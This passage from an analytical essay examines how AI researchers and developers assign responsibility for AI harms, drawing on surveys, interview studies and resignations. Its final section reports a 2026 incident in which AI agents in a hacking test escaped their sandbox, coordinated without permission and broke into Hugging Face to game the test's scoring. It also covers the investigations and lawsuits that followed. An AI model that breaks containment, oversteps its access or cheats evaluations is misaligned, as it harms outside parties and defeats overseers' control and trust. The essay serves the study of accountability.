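These answers suggest that the malicious-actor framing is more likely than talk of extinction to let AI researchers feel that the danger is somebody else's fault. Nearly a quarter of the answers concerned what people do with AI after it leaves the laboratory. O'Donovan and colleagues see some evidence of a "division of moral labour", in which scientists answer for the research and society answers for its uses. Karanam, who read and sorted the answers, reports in *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* that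 few respondents said which misuse they had in mind, and she warns that such vagueness can hide who is responsible. Still, one respondent's list of bad actors included armed forces and "profit-hungry corporations", so worrying about malicious use does not always mean excusing the industry.

O'Donovan and colleagues compared respondents' worries by gender, employer, optimism and several beliefs, but not by their answers about responsibility. About 125 people named existential risk, which would be enough for a rough comparison. That comparison would still measure whom they want to hold responsible, not whether they feel responsible themselves. Of the respondents, 77% worked in universities or research organisations, and a university theorist could want companies to answer for their products without feeling that her own papers contributed to them.

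One published comparison suggests that fear and restraint do not always go together. About half the researchers thought artificial general intelligence was inevitable. They were more likely than those who doubted this to worry most about extinction or control (5% versus 1%), but also more likely to want AI developed as quickly as possible. The people with that worry may not have been the ones who wanted speed, since 95% of the group named some other worry. But believing that the technology will arrive whatever anyone does gives researchers an excuse for helping to build it.

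*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) came closer to measuring a sense of duty. Field surveyed 111 AI experts, mostly academics, and 77% agreed that technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, while 43% agreed that people generally overstate those risks. If everyone rated both statements, at least 20% (77 + 43 − 100) think researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks even though they also think people overstate them.

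| Average agreement, from 1 to 5 | Safety researchers | Academics | Industry |
|---|---|---|---|
| People overstate catastrophic risks | 1.57 | 3.27 | 3.57 |
| Technical AI researchers should be concerned about them | 4.71 | 3.95 | 3.71 |
| Safety work often slows progress and wastes time | 2.14 | 2.29 | 1.86 |

The most worried group agreed most strongly that researchers should be concerned, which is some evidence against the idea that frightening scenarios make people feel less responsible. The evidence is weak because Field's sample included only about ten safety researchers and fewer than 20 people from industry. People also choose safety research because they already think somebody ought to do it. And being concerned is a modest duty, because an engineer can fulfil it without changing anything she does at work.

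Researchers could adapt Field's method to test the claim about framing. His experts rated these statements, read one of four passages assigned at random, and then rated the statements again. Three passages were warnings about technology, including a vivid scenario of the near future. The fourth, a magazine article about preventing malicious use of AI, was the neutral comparison. A new version could add a passage about skipped tests and replace the statement "technical AI researchers should be concerned" with "preventing this is part of my job".

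### Older surveys

Zhang, Anderljung and colleagues (2021), in *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, surveyed 524 machine-learning researchers and asked some of them what they would do themselves. *AI Engineers Weigh In on AI Ethics* reports that 31% would resign if their job required them to work on AI weapons. This question is more personal than whether "the people who create AI systems" should answer for those systems. But it concerns weapons that people build deliberately, and, like the test of the ACM's code of ethics, the survey recorded only what people said they would do.

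In the same survey, 68% wanted the field to give safety a higher priority. The question defined safety as making systems more robust, more trustworthy and better at doing what their operators intend, which sounds like good engineering. Support might have been lower or higher if the question had defined safety as preventing extinction.

The best-known surveys of AI researchers come from AI Impacts, an organisation that studies the future of AI. In its 2023 survey of 2,778 researchers, the median estimate of the chance that AI will lead to human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of power was 5%. The mean was 16.2%, because a minority gave very high estimates. O'Donovan and colleagues object that AI Impacts treated researchers as forecasters with special access to the truth. The estimates also don't measure how responsible researchers feel, since people can forecast an outcome whether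 or not they have any control over it. Two researchers could both answer 5%, one because she thinks her own safety work is keeping the figure low, and the other because he thinks other people's carelessness is keeping it high.

TIME's *Katja Grace*, a profile of the survey's leader, reported that the researchers agreed on the need to prioritize safety research. That leaves open who should do the research and whether anyone else needs to act.

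### Experts who hold the developers responsible

The 272 experts in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* were more alarmed than most AI researchers seem to be. They thought 18 of 24 risks each had at least a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe, such as more than a million deaths, within five years. For nearly all 24 risks, they gave developers of general-purpose AI a median responsibility rating of 4 or 5 out of 5, where 5 means "primarily responsible". They rated governments, regulators and standards bodies similarly. One expert wrote, "I cannot overstate how much more responsible the 'upstream' actors are".

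But of the 227 experts who described their employer, 102 worked at universities and only nine (4.0%) at the upstream companies that build the most advanced AI. Like the app developers in 2018, most held somebody else responsible. They may well be right, because those companies decide how to design and train the models. Still, the ratings cannot show whether people inside the companies agree. Even if the nine had answered separately, they would have been too few to represent thousands of engineers.

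The research team also worries that when many organisations share responsibility, none of them may accept it. Experts rated deployers, infrastructure providers and users as at least moderately responsible for many of the risks. A company that buys an agent could point to the high rating for developers, and a developer could point to the equally high rating for governments.

The public distinguishes more sharply between companies and their staff. YouGov asked Britons who bears the most responsibility when an AI system under test breaks into other organisations' computers. 56% chose the company that built and deployed the system, and 14% chose the individual researchers or engineers.

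*Unmitigated?* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) compared the expert ratings with public documents from 200 of the world's largest listed companies. Companies in the roles that experts considered most responsible for a risk were no more likely than others to acknowledge it. Among developers of general-purpose AI, 85% acknowledged discrimination but only 15% misalignment. Almost no company mentioned the danger that competition leads developers to neglect safety, which is the core of the structural framing.

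These documents are a poor guide to what engineers feel. Companies write them for investors and regulators, and a company may manage a danger without mentioning it in public. The sample also leaves out several developers of the most capable models, which were not listed on a stock exchange. The comparison does show that an outside expert's view of a company's responsibility can differ greatly from the company's public account of its risks.

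### People who acted on their fears

The best evidence that fear of catastrophe can make practitioners feel responsible is what some of them have done. In June 2024, thirteen current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter, "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence". They described risks ranging from greater inequality to human extinction, and argued that without effective government oversight, employees were among the few people who could hold AI companies to account. They asked the companies to stop suppressing criticism about risk, provide an anonymous way to report concerns, and promise not to retaliate. All four signatories who still worked at OpenAI left out their names, which suggests that they did not feel safe speaking openly.

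A year earlier, the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic had joined hundreds of others in signing a one-sentence statement by the non-profit Center for AI Safety that reducing the risk of extinction from AI "should be a global priority". The statement did not specify who should reduce the risk, so signatories could agree with it fully without changing how they worked. The 2024 letter was about as frightening, but it contained specific demands addressed to named kinds of people.

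Others gave up jobs or money. Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI in April 2024 because he had lost confidence that it would act responsibly. He refused to sign an agreement not to criticise the company, although he expected to lose shares that made up most of his family's wealth. OpenAI later said it would not enforce such agreements. Jan Leike, who helped lead OpenAI's research on controlling very capable AI, resigned in May 2024 and wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products".

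These cases do not show that descriptions of catastrophe are enough on their own to make practitioners feel responsible. Leike feared a catastrophe, but he resigned over a much more ordinary complaint, that his company was putting products ahead of precautions. The people who wrote the letter also objected to particular rules at particular companies. Both cases combined a frightening account of what might happen with something close to the negligence framing. The two may work better together, because the first explains why a lapse matters and the second identifies something a person can change.

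People who fear AI can also excuse their own part in it. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, resigned from Google in 2023 so that he could speak freely about the dangers, and *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) reports his estimate of the chance of extinction from uncontrolled AI as 50%. Just after resigning, he told the *New York Times* that he regretted part of his life's work but consoled himself with "the normal excuse" that somebody else would have done it if he hadn't, which is almost word for word the structural excuse.

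Dario Amodei, who left OpenAI and helped found Anthropic, has put the chance of a civilisation-scale catastrophe at 10% to 25%. Anthropic's usual defence is that powerful AI is coming anyway, so cautious developers should be among those who build it. That may be a sincere way of taking responsibility or a more ambitious form of Hinton's excuse, and we can't tell which from Amodei's estimate alone.

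Nobody has counted the practitioners who fear AI but have done nothing about it. *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?* (2026), by an academic AI researcher, says that some of the researcher's colleagues expect AI to surpass people at every cognitive task soon, but "otherwise seem to live their lives as before". *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (Klainerman, 2026) cites a report that Marcus Williams of OpenAI put the risk of extinction within three years at 70% without regulation or a coordinated slowdown. Someone who believes that may stay at the company because he hopes to make it safer. But regulation and a coordinated slowdown depend on governments and the whole industry, which an individual engineer can do little to change.

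To learn whether fear makes people act, researchers would have to follow a large group of practitioners from before they became worried. Looking back at those who resigned makes the effect seem stronger than it is, because equally worried people who kept quiet left no public record.

### When safety becomes a specialist's job

Many people who fear AI respond by making safety their career. Paul Christiano, who estimates the risk at 50%, helped create a method of training AI on human feedback while at OpenAI, and later left to found an alignment research organisation. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* credits the method with making ChatGPT possible, so his case shows how hard it can be to separate safety work from product work.

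Specialists can give a danger the time and skill it needs, but their presence can also give everyone else a reason to stop thinking about it, as the presence of other listeners did in the bystander experiment. In July 2023 OpenAI created a "Superalignment" team to work out how to control AI systems much smarter than people, and promised it a fifth of the computing power the company had secured by then. An engineer on another team might reasonably have concluded that the problem was now the Superalignment team's responsibility.

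OpenAI disbanded the team in May 2024, after Leike and its other leader, Ilya Sutskever, had left. The company said it would integrate the work more deeply into its other research. This could have spread responsibility to many more engineers or left no one responsible, depending on whether managers gave those engineers time for the work and checked it. When the most worried employees resign, their warnings may reach more people outside the company, but fewer people remain inside to raise objections in meetings.

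Field's survey suggests that safety was already a separate specialty with its own body of knowledge. Instrumental convergence, the idea that advanced AI systems tend to pursue similar sub-goals such as self-preservation, is a basic concept in safety research, but 63% of the experts had at most heard of it. The safety researchers knew less than other experts about some of the harder ideas in machine learning. People who thought of AI as an uncontrollable agent were also less likely to work as engineers.

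Field found that the least concerned experts knew the least about safety concepts, and he suggests teaching these concepts first. That might help if the experts are unconcerned because they don't know the concepts. But the causation may run the other way, since people who consider a danger remote have little reason to learn its vocabulary. Engineers also don't need the phrase "instrumental convergence" to take precautions. The engineer whose agent deleted a customer's records needed a backup and narrower permissions, which any experienced database administrator could have suggested.

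A useful study would survey engineers before and after their employer creates a safety team, along with engineers at companies that do not create one. If engineers at the first group of companies became less likely to see safety as part of their job, specialisation would have a drawback. If they asked the new team for advice and ran more tests, the team would have made them feel more responsible.

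### Does talk of extinction put other researchers off?

Some researchers may never reach the point of sharing the work, because the usual description of AI safety makes them think it is not for them. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh (2025), in *AI Safety for Everyone*, argue that treating safety as mainly a matter of existential risk has three drawbacks:

- It may exclude researchers and practitioners who care about safety for other reasons.
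- It may mislead the public into thinking that safety is only about extinction.
- It may make people who reject predictions of extinction resist safety measures in general.

Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh reviewed 383 research papers to show how much the narrow description of AI safety leaves out. The largest group dealt with noise and outliers, such as wrong labels in training data that make a system less accurate. Others dealt with attacks on AI systems, or with robots and software agents that do something dangerous while learning. Only a few discussed existential risk directly. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh conclude that AI safety continues the work of engineers who made aircraft and power stations safer. On this account, an engineer who has spent ten years making a classifier more reliable has been working on AI safety.

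The review is good evidence that the field is broad, but it does not measure whether anyone feels excluded. Its selection of sources would also tend to make existential risk look like a smaller part of the field. The search terms included "robust" as well as "safe" and "align", which brought in many papers on reliability, although the review dropped those that gave no clear safety motive. It left out LessWrong and similar forums, where people often debate existential risk, and could not fully cover unpublished research by AI companies.

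*AI Risk Skepticism* (2021) offers one explanation for how exclusion might work. It suggests that sensational journalism has given many AI researchers a "Terminator-aversion", so that any mention of AI risk reminds them of Hollywood. Such a researcher might ignore a sensible warning about an agent's permissions because the person giving it also talks about extinction.

Field's figures give some reason to doubt the third drawback, because his small group of industry respondents agreed most strongly that people overstate catastrophic risks but also disagreed most strongly that safety work wastes time. They may have been thinking of ordinary testing when they rated safety work, which would support Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh's call for a broader description of the field.

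Another reply is that AI can already do so much that people need to speculate far less about catastrophic risk. *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?* makes this argument and attributes academics' caution partly to the "AI winters", periods when earlier researchers had damaged the field's reputation by promising too much. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh searched for papers in November 2023, when it was easier to separate present faults from future catastrophes. An engineer who restricts what an agent can do today may be reducing both kinds of risk, whether or not she believes in the catastrophic kind.

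Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh do not want research on existential risk to stop, and hope a more varied group of researchers will bring fresh perspectives to it. An AI company could test whether describing safety work in terms of existential risk keeps people away. It could advertise the same job in two ways, as preventing human extinction and as keeping its systems reliable, and compare who applies.

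## How do AI developers explain which harms are theirs?

A survey can show that a developer holds managers responsible, but not how she decides whether a particular harm concerns her. Several research teams have interviewed developers about the systems they were building. Most knew that AI could hurt people. They readily took responsibility for the quality of their own code, but tended to attribute other harms to a client, a user, another team or the data.

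### "No one is going to die"

*Ethically Aligned Design of Autonomous Systems* (Vakkuri, Kemell and colleagues, 2019) reports interviews with six people at five companies, whose work ranged from medical software to vehicles. All six agreed that ethics was useful to their organisation but said that their AI development practices did not take it into account.

Five of the developers worried that their systems might cause harm, but they thought mainly of physical harm. Some concluded that a purely digital product, such as software for analysing business data, could do no direct harm even if it went wrong. The developer who worked on healthcare software took a more personal view than the others and felt directly responsible for the well-being of some users.

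Members of the same team also interviewed eight people on three projects building healthcare prototypes. *Implementing Ethics in AI* (Vakkuri, Kemell and Abrahamsson, 2019) reports that these developers considered only physical harm relevant and thought their systems could do none. One analyst, who was working on a tool to detect social marginalisation, acknowledged that it might misdirect a region's funds or lead a school to do something useless, "but no one is going to die because of it". The developers of another tool, which could affect the diagnosis of memory illnesses, stressed that it did not make the formal diagnosis.

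This is the closest evidence on how developers weigh dramatic harm against routine harm, because the developers were talking about their own work. They seem to have judged harm by whether anyone could be injured or killed. Most harm from software, such as the loss of a customer's records, doesn't meet that standard, and frequent talk of catastrophe might make it seem smaller still. But the published results don't connect the developers' standard with anything they had read about AI risk, so it may just reflect what most people mean by "dangerous". One patient's death is also far smaller in scale than the disasters in the dramatic-failure framing. Perhaps developers feel responsible when they can picture an injured person, however few people are at risk.

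Even that depends largely on one healthcare developer. The interviewee from the vehicle company also worked on something that could kill people, but the researchers found no clear motive for that person's concern about harm. The eight people working on the healthcare prototypes did not share the healthcare developer's feeling, possibly because their tools were further from real patients. The two papers include only 14 interviews in total, and Vakkuri and colleagues warn that the sample of eight is too small for far-reaching conclusions.

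Developers did accept responsibility for programming errors. "I aim to make error free software," said the analyst who had pointed out that nobody would die. The developers saw this as a professional duty and could describe how they met it. An advantage of the negligence framing is that it appeals to the same duty. But the developers applied that duty only to their code, and none of the three healthcare projects had prepared for misuse or for unexpected behaviour once the system was running. An engineer could meet this standard by writing code without errors and still lose data because an AI agent she used deleted the wrong records.

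The six people at the five companies also left the main responsibility with users. A doctor, for example, was supposed to judge the system's suggestions critically. Yet the developers thought users knew too little about technology to benefit from seeing how the system worked. The chief technology officer of one company said that workers at a paper plant didn't need to know what happened inside the system. Users seem poorly placed to be the last safeguard against errors in a system that nobody has explained to them.

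### Somebody else's module

Widder and Nafus (2022), in *Dislocated Accountabilities in the AI Supply Chain*, interviewed 27 AI engineers at companies, universities and open-source projects. The engineers consistently acknowledged that AI could do harm, but nearly always considered preventing it someone else's job.

Widder and Nafus explain this partly by how programmers divide a large program into modules, self-contained parts that connect in agreed ways. A programmer can use a module without knowing what happens inside it, which saves a lot of time. Companies divide their staff in a similar way, so each team can concentrate on its own part.

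This adds to the problem of many hands by explaining why each person sincerely sees the harm as somebody else's and can point to someone who seems to have more control. An engineer who builds a general-purpose component can imagine so many uses for it that no particular use seems to be her concern. The engineer who assembles the final product can see what it is for, but people she has never met built much of it.

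One participant compared himself to someone who makes pipe-making equipment. If a customer used the pipe for gun barrels, he didn't know how he could stop the harm, "because I didn't make the gun". Another engineer had used existing parts to build a machine translation demo. He did not take full responsibility for the software framework, because others had written it. He did not check the translations for bias, because his audience cared about speed and accuracy scores, and he expected the next engineer to know about the problem. He left the final responsibility to the client who would offer the service to the public.

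Being closer to the customer did not necessarily make developers feel more responsible. A technical lead at a company that made virtual-reality software for defence clients was relieved that programme managers dealt with the clients. He said this allowed him to "turn a blind eye to certain social aspects".

Like Bandura's examples of sentences without an actor, the engineers often used the passive voice for decisions they could have made differently. The translation engineer, for example, said that the data "was taken from official available sources". To Widder and Nafus, he sounded as if he was stating facts, not making excuses. If they were right, he really did not feel responsible, which is easier to detect in an interview than in a survey.

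Managers reinforced the division. One engineer said nobody had given him time to think about responsible AI, so it was not part of his work. Some teams gave their ethics paperwork to contractors. At another company, an engineer learned from an announcement that executives had cancelled two of his team's large contracts for ethical reasons. He agreed with the decision but wished he could have taken part in it.

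Several things reconnected engineers with the people their work affected:

- **Customers:** one company released its software both as open source and as a download that required an email address. A participant who worked there preferred the download, because the company could then keep in touch with its customers.
- **Reputation:** engineers worried that a harmful use might "come back" to them, and one said that bad publicity had led his company to drop a client.
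- **Colleagues as test subjects:** a team building a body scanner scanned one another and discussed their reactions, which were often very personal.
- **Friends' questions:** an engineer who worked on a general-purpose AI framework found it hard to answer people who asked whether he was helping drones to kill. "How much am I involved in that?" he wondered.

Another engineer watched videos a client had supplied to train a system. They showed garment workers working from six in the morning until nine at night. The client called the project "object tracking", but she realised that the software would record resting workers as doing nothing. Her team kept giving the project low priority until the client withdrew.

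In most of these cases, the engineer learned who might get hurt or had to explain her work to an outsider, and nobody had to accuse her of negligence. This fits the hospital experiment, where a sign about patients worked better than one about the staff's own health. But these are individual stories with no comparison group. An engineer who worries about reputation may also put more effort into avoiding publicity than into preventing harm.

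### Responsible for how, but not for what

Orr and Davis (2020), in *Attributions of ethical responsibility by Artificial Intelligence practitioners*, interviewed 21 practitioners in Australia, divided equally among universities, government and private companies. They found that the practitioners assigned responsibility both to the powerful people who commissioned a system and to whoever used it afterwards.

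Practitioners looked first to the law. One in the public sector said that an organisation always concentrates on "am I going to break the law?" and that whether something is ethical is merely nice to think about. Others relied on their employer's values. One praised a "highly, highly ethical company" whose motto guided its work, but could not remember what the motto stood for. Practitioners also deferred to clients, even when they disliked the results. Once the system was in use, they assigned part of the responsibility to its users and part to the machine, which might keep learning in ways they could not foresee.

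Practitioners still accepted some of the responsibility, because nobody else understood the technical work. As one put it, there is always someone "telling you what to do, not how to do it". Many shortcuts happen in this technical work. An academic who wanted to improve a system without spending a week on it said, "I have only got the afternoon". A practitioner who says the client decides what to build can still hardly deny responsibility for a test that only she knows how to run. The negligence framing therefore applies to the part of the work that practitioners already consider theirs.

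Developers' acceptance of responsibility has limits. One academic imagined having to justify a fatal medical error after a proper safety analysis had missed the fault, "not because we were negligent, but just because it is so complicated". This excuse may sometimes be true, but the academic offered it before any accident had happened, and it explicitly denies negligence. Developers accused of carelessness might respond with the same denial, but they would find it harder to avoid a question about which cases their safety analysis covered.

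### When other people misuse the tool

Open-source developers usually have no client to defer to, and they more often excused themselves by saying they could not control other people. *Limits and Possibilities for “Ethical AI” in Open Source* (Widder, Nafus and colleagues, 2022) reports on interviews with 11 people involved in a project for making deepfakes, videos in which software replaces one person's face with another's. A 2019 study had found that 96% of deepfakes online were pornography made without the subject's consent.

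The project's leaders opposed such uses and banned anyone who discussed sexual material in their forums. But they had released the code under a licence that lets people use it for any purpose, and they now felt unable to stop those uses. Allowing any use is a common principle in open source. Stack Overflow's *Can you stop your open source project from being used for evil* (2022) quotes the Open Source Initiative as saying that "giving everyone freedom means giving evil people freedom, too".

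The leaders had considered a filter to block pornography and a watermark to identify fakes. Many participants saw no point, because anyone could remove them from public code. One leader feared that users would move to a copy of the project that had no ethical rules or moderators. That worry is reasonable, but an imperfect safeguard can still help. An engineer in the study of 27 said his team had removed parts of a tool that made it too easy to turn face-detection software into software that identifies people, although a determined user could still do so with more work.

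Participants also said that deepfakes would spread no matter what they did. One leader, whose software had probably been used to try to influence an election, said that the people behind the attempt would otherwise have found another app. He thought such things would happen "whether or not I participated". Geoffrey Hinton consoled himself about his life's work with similar reasoning.

These interviews offer some support for the worry about the malicious-actor framing, since people who built a tool explained its worst effects by what others did with it. But the misuse was real, and describing it differently would not have removed it. The developers also emphasised their lack of control more than the guilt of the people who made the pornography. And they still felt some responsibility, or they would not have bothered with rules and moderators.

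The researchers distinguish harm that comes from how people build a system from harm that comes from how others use it. Anyone can inspect open source code, which helps expose errors and hidden malware but does little to limit harmful use. Similarly, developers in companies welcome efforts to build a system better but not to "police" its use, according to Stack Overflow's *Ethical AI isn't just how you build it* (2022). By the time engineers apply their employer's ethical guidelines, someone senior has often already decided to build the system for a particular client.

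### Blaming the data

Anthis, Brynjolfsson and Evans (2026), in *Method, Mind, and Morality*, studied how AI professionals use frames to make sense of the technology. They interviewed 44 people, 30 in 2021 and 27 in 2023, with 13 taking part both times. They chose the interview topics by analysing newspaper articles and social media posts, which contained frames such as job replacement, bias and existential risk.

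When participants discussed who was responsible for AI's effects on society, they most often blamed the data. Simon, who sold AI tools for customer service, said in 2021 that people were building "bits on bits on bits on bits", and that as a result nobody was fully accountable. In 2023 he said that a computer was only as biased as the data people put into it.

Blaming the data is a weak excuse for a developer who chose it or could have examined it, as some participants said. Manish argued that developers "can't blindly close our eyes" and blame what went into the system. Divya first said that responsibility did not lie with any specific group, then added that only developers who understood the data could remove the bias.

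Participants also tended to leave difficult trade-offs to others. Marco, who had a senior position in AI policy, saw his role as telling decision-makers about conflicting goals and letting them choose. Erik was an exception. When a government offered his company a project to automate decisions about university scholarships, he blocked it and tried to persuade the government that it was a bad idea, although his company would have gained from the work.

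Anthis and colleagues studied both frames and responsibility, but they do not report whether participants who favoured one frame felt more responsible than those who favoured another. They recruited participants through LinkedIn events, and many were managers. An engineer who spends her day fixing data might be either more or less inclined to blame it than a manager.

Interviews from 2023 or earlier also provide little evidence about developers who now let AI agents write much of their code. A developer can treat an agent rather like another module, accepting what it produces without looking inside, so she might feel less responsible for its errors. However, participants in the study by Seo, Deldari and Mentis remained fairly willing to answer for AI-written code even as it felt less like their own. The developers in the healthcare projects took pride in writing code without errors. If an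 agent writes the code, that pride may lead them to check it carefully, or it may fade.

### Do developers lack concern, or power?

Developers might be giving all these explanations as a polite way of saying they can't do anything about the harms. If so, describing AI risk differently would mostly make them feel worse.

Widder, Zhen and colleagues make the best case for this view in *It's about power* (2023). They collected 115 survey responses from software engineers about ethical concerns with systems they had worked on, and interviewed 21 of the engineers. The research was not limited to AI, although most interviewees worked on "smart" systems of some kind.

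One interviewee raised concerns about errors on two projects, but only one of those concerns suited the people in charge. On the first project, he reported an error in a simulation of construction cranes. His colleagues welcomed the warning because there had been several well-publicised crane accidents, and they investigated and corrected a data-entry mistake. On the other project, a client wanted him to round off the map coordinates of houses, which would have wrongly denied some people insurance. He had lost belongings in a flood himself, and suggested that the program mark doubtful cases for a further check. The client told him she didn't care, his manager threatened to fire him, and he resigned.

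Other engineers described what gave them power or took it away. One felt able to leave a job after receiving life insurance money when his father died. Another explained that Indian engineers on American work visas may have to leave the country if they don't find a new job quickly. A developer of hospital software refused to release a rushed update that he thought would endanger patients. He told his manager to discipline or fire him, and the managers reconsidered the update.

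A survey of 421 developers by researchers in Oslo is consistent with this. IT Brew's *What to do when faced with a moral dilemma as a developer* (2026) reports that more than half had regretted the social impact of a project at their current company, yet 74% would build a feature that restricted certain freedoms. The researchers warned that refusing could be "career-limiting". But developers who regret a project may have seen no problem until it was finished.

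Lack of power does not explain every case. The translation engineer could have checked a sample of his own translations for bias. The defence contractor's technical lead had access to customers but wanted less of it. Neither needed to defy a manager or risk losing a visa to act. The studies also recruited different people. Widder and colleagues sought engineers who had ethical concerns, so their results cannot show how many engineers have no such concerns.

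Developers who feel powerless may also become indifferent. After the flood insurance dispute, the developer approached new jobs by "trying to not get too involved", so he could leave more easily. Another interviewee said that people with families to support can talk themselves into believing they have no choice. An engineer who has done this for years might sincerely tell an interviewer that the harm is not her responsibility.

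Researchers could look for cases in which the two explanations predict different behaviour.

| Situation | If engineers mainly lack power | If they mainly don't see the harm as theirs |
|---|---|---|
| A precaution takes an hour and needs nobody's permission | Most take it | Many skip it |
| An engineer gains savings, seniority or a secure visa | She objects more often | She behaves much as before |
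| The company lets staff refuse a project without penalty | Many of those who dislike it refuse | Few think of refusing |
| A manager orders a harmful feature | She objects, stalls or feels distressed | She builds it without much thought |

None of these signs is conclusive on its own. An engineer may skip a one-hour precaution because she has other work to finish, and a promotion may change her values as well as her power.

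Adding a second difference to the database test could better separate the explanations. Practitioners would read either the rogue-system or the negligence version of the deleted-records story, and half of each group would also receive real authority to delay a release on their own project without penalty. Researchers would ask participants whether preventing such a loss was part of their job and, separately, whether they could prevent it. They would then record who delayed a release to run a missing test. If authority led people to run the test whichever version they had read, employers should give engineers more time and protection before worrying about language. If the negligence version led people to run the test only when they also had authority, changing the description would help but would not be enough.

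## How were the AI failures of 2025 and 2026 explained?

On 27 June 2026, a monitoring tool flagged suspicious activity in a test of OpenAI's AI agents. On-call staff investigated and advised that the test did not need to stop. Two weeks later, agents in another run of the same test broke into an outside company. OpenAI, outside investigators, state governments and the press gave that decision very different weight when they explained what had gone wrong.

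### The break-in at Hugging Face

Hugging Face runs a website where people share AI models and data. In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a test made up of hacking problems got out of their isolated environment, cooperated without permission and broke into Hugging Face's systems to cheat on the test. KQED reported that Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion on its own, days before OpenAI connected the attack to its test.

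OpenAI published its explanation on 26 August in a technical report and a blog post, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). The report lists several earlier occasions when staff noticed that something was wrong.

| Date | What staff noticed | What they did |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | An internal team saw an agent using an improvised message board, and agents going online without permission | The warning apparently did not reach the leaders who handled the trouble in July |
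| 27 June | An alert led responders to the hacking test and the message board | On-call staff advised that the test could continue |
| 5 July | A shared service had failed, and responders found that agents had taken control of it | Staff closed some routes and rebuilt the service, and testing resumed on 7 July |
| 16–17 July | Hugging Face announced that it had suffered a break-in | OpenAI contacted it as a customer, to ask about its own data |
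| 19–21 July | Another alert led staff to evidence that OpenAI's agents were involved | OpenAI stopped the tests, told Hugging Face and informed the public |

The responders on 27 June found the message board, but the leaders who dealt with the failed service a week later did not know the board existed. This is a small example of what Vaughan called structural secrecy.

OpenAI blamed the agents' misalignment, which its own training had partly encouraged by sometimes rewarding cheating. It also blamed gaps in its safeguards and a weak response to early warnings. This explanation combines the rogue-system framing with something close to the negligence framing.

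The gaps in the safeguards are the clearest case of a missing precaution. OpenAI had switched off the filters that stop customers from using its models for hacking, which was reasonable in a test of how well the models could hack. But it also didn't run its monitors, which check a model's written reasoning for signs of trouble, even though using them need not have spoiled the measurement. OpenAI estimates that its current monitors would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in. That estimate benefits from hindsight, since OpenAI improved the monitors after learning what to look for.

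The test also made trouble more likely. It had 898 problems, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved, and its creators had suggested that some might be impossible. These 198 made up 93% of the problems the agents discussed on the message board. A more cautious team might have removed them, or made sure the agents could give up.

Like Thompson's drilling executive, OpenAI's staff could have expected a failure of this kind without knowing how it would happen. OpenAI describes cheating by AI models as a long-standing problem, and its staff had seen agents going online without permission in May. In OpenAI's defence, the agents escaped through previously unknown software flaws, and the technical report describes the events as a "rare and unexpected confluence".

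OpenAI was less consistent about whether its staff had been at fault. In the technical report, it wrote that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response", which means only that an earlier response was possible. The blog post, published the same day, has nearly the same sentence with "should have", which is an admission that somebody fell short.

OpenAI also called the break-in a "warning shot" for itself and the world. The phrase was not just a company's excuse, since one of the outside investigators, writing for Planned Obsolescence, called the attack a major warning shot too. But it understates the attack, because a warning shot is meant to miss and this attack hit a real company. It also directs attention to the whole industry and to the larger disaster that might come next.

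### What the outside investigators examined

OpenAI invited METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, to investigate with help from Redwood Research, an AI safety group. Three people spent six days at OpenAI's offices. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) answers seven questions that the investigators had agreed with OpenAI. Six were about the models, their instructions and their conduct. METR added the seventh, about whether the test had contributed, at OpenAI's request.

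As Greenblatt (2026) also points out in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, the agreement excluded the questions of how well the safeguards had worked and whether OpenAI had investigated itself properly. METR therefore had no mandate to ask why on-call staff had let the test continue. It spoke to nine OpenAI researchers, but only about the agents and the data. It traced much of the coordination to a single agent, which it identified by the name the agent had given itself.

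METR and OpenAI emphasised different motives for the attack. OpenAI put more weight on the agents' search for solutions to the problems, although its blog post adds that many agents kept attacking Hugging Face after they had the answers because they were worried about how the test would be scored. METR concluded that the agents were mainly concerned with the scoring and wanted to learn how it worked so they could fool it. Which motive was stronger matters to anyone training the next model, but it does not explain what the staff did.

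The federal investigators of the Uber crash, by contrast, examined the operator, her supervisors and the company's safety policies. METR is not a regulator and depended on OpenAI for access. It accepted about $400,000 worth of free computing but no other payment. OpenAI could remove confidential information from its report. METR acknowledged considering whether the report might discourage other companies from inviting investigators, but stood by its conclusions.

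Like OpenAI, METR wanted to focus on the agents. According to The Decoder, it had already proposed that investigations of such incidents should centre on the agents' "motives" and how training and deployment had produced them. Examining how the motives were produced would also involve the people who trained and deployed the agents, but the agreement with OpenAI did not cover how the behaviour had arisen in training.

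### What the lawsuits allege

State officials focused much more on the company. On 16 November, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI, alleging that it knowingly developed advanced models without necessary safeguards and misled the public about their safety. *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026) reports that Bonta wants a judge to make the company change its practices and give up any profits from the risky ones. He called the attack "entirely foreseeable", according to *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (Huo, 2026).

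"Foreseeable" suggests negligence, but "knowingly" is a more serious accusation, closer to recklessness. Katz (2026), in *California Sues OpenAI Over Alleged AI Cyberattacks, Safety Failures*, reports an allegation that experimental agents escaped containment more than 80 times, which might support the more serious accusation. A company could plausibly be surprised by one escape, but hardly by another after dozens. The number is weaker evidence if staff discovered most of the escapes only when they later reviewed the records.

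Bonta acknowledged that the agents misbehaved, but he held OpenAI responsible for building them. He wrote that the company had "developed, trained and evaluated dangerous models that fail to follow instructions". He had little choice in a lawsuit, because California cannot collect anything from an AI, even though some of the mock jurors described earlier gave the AI a share of the fault.

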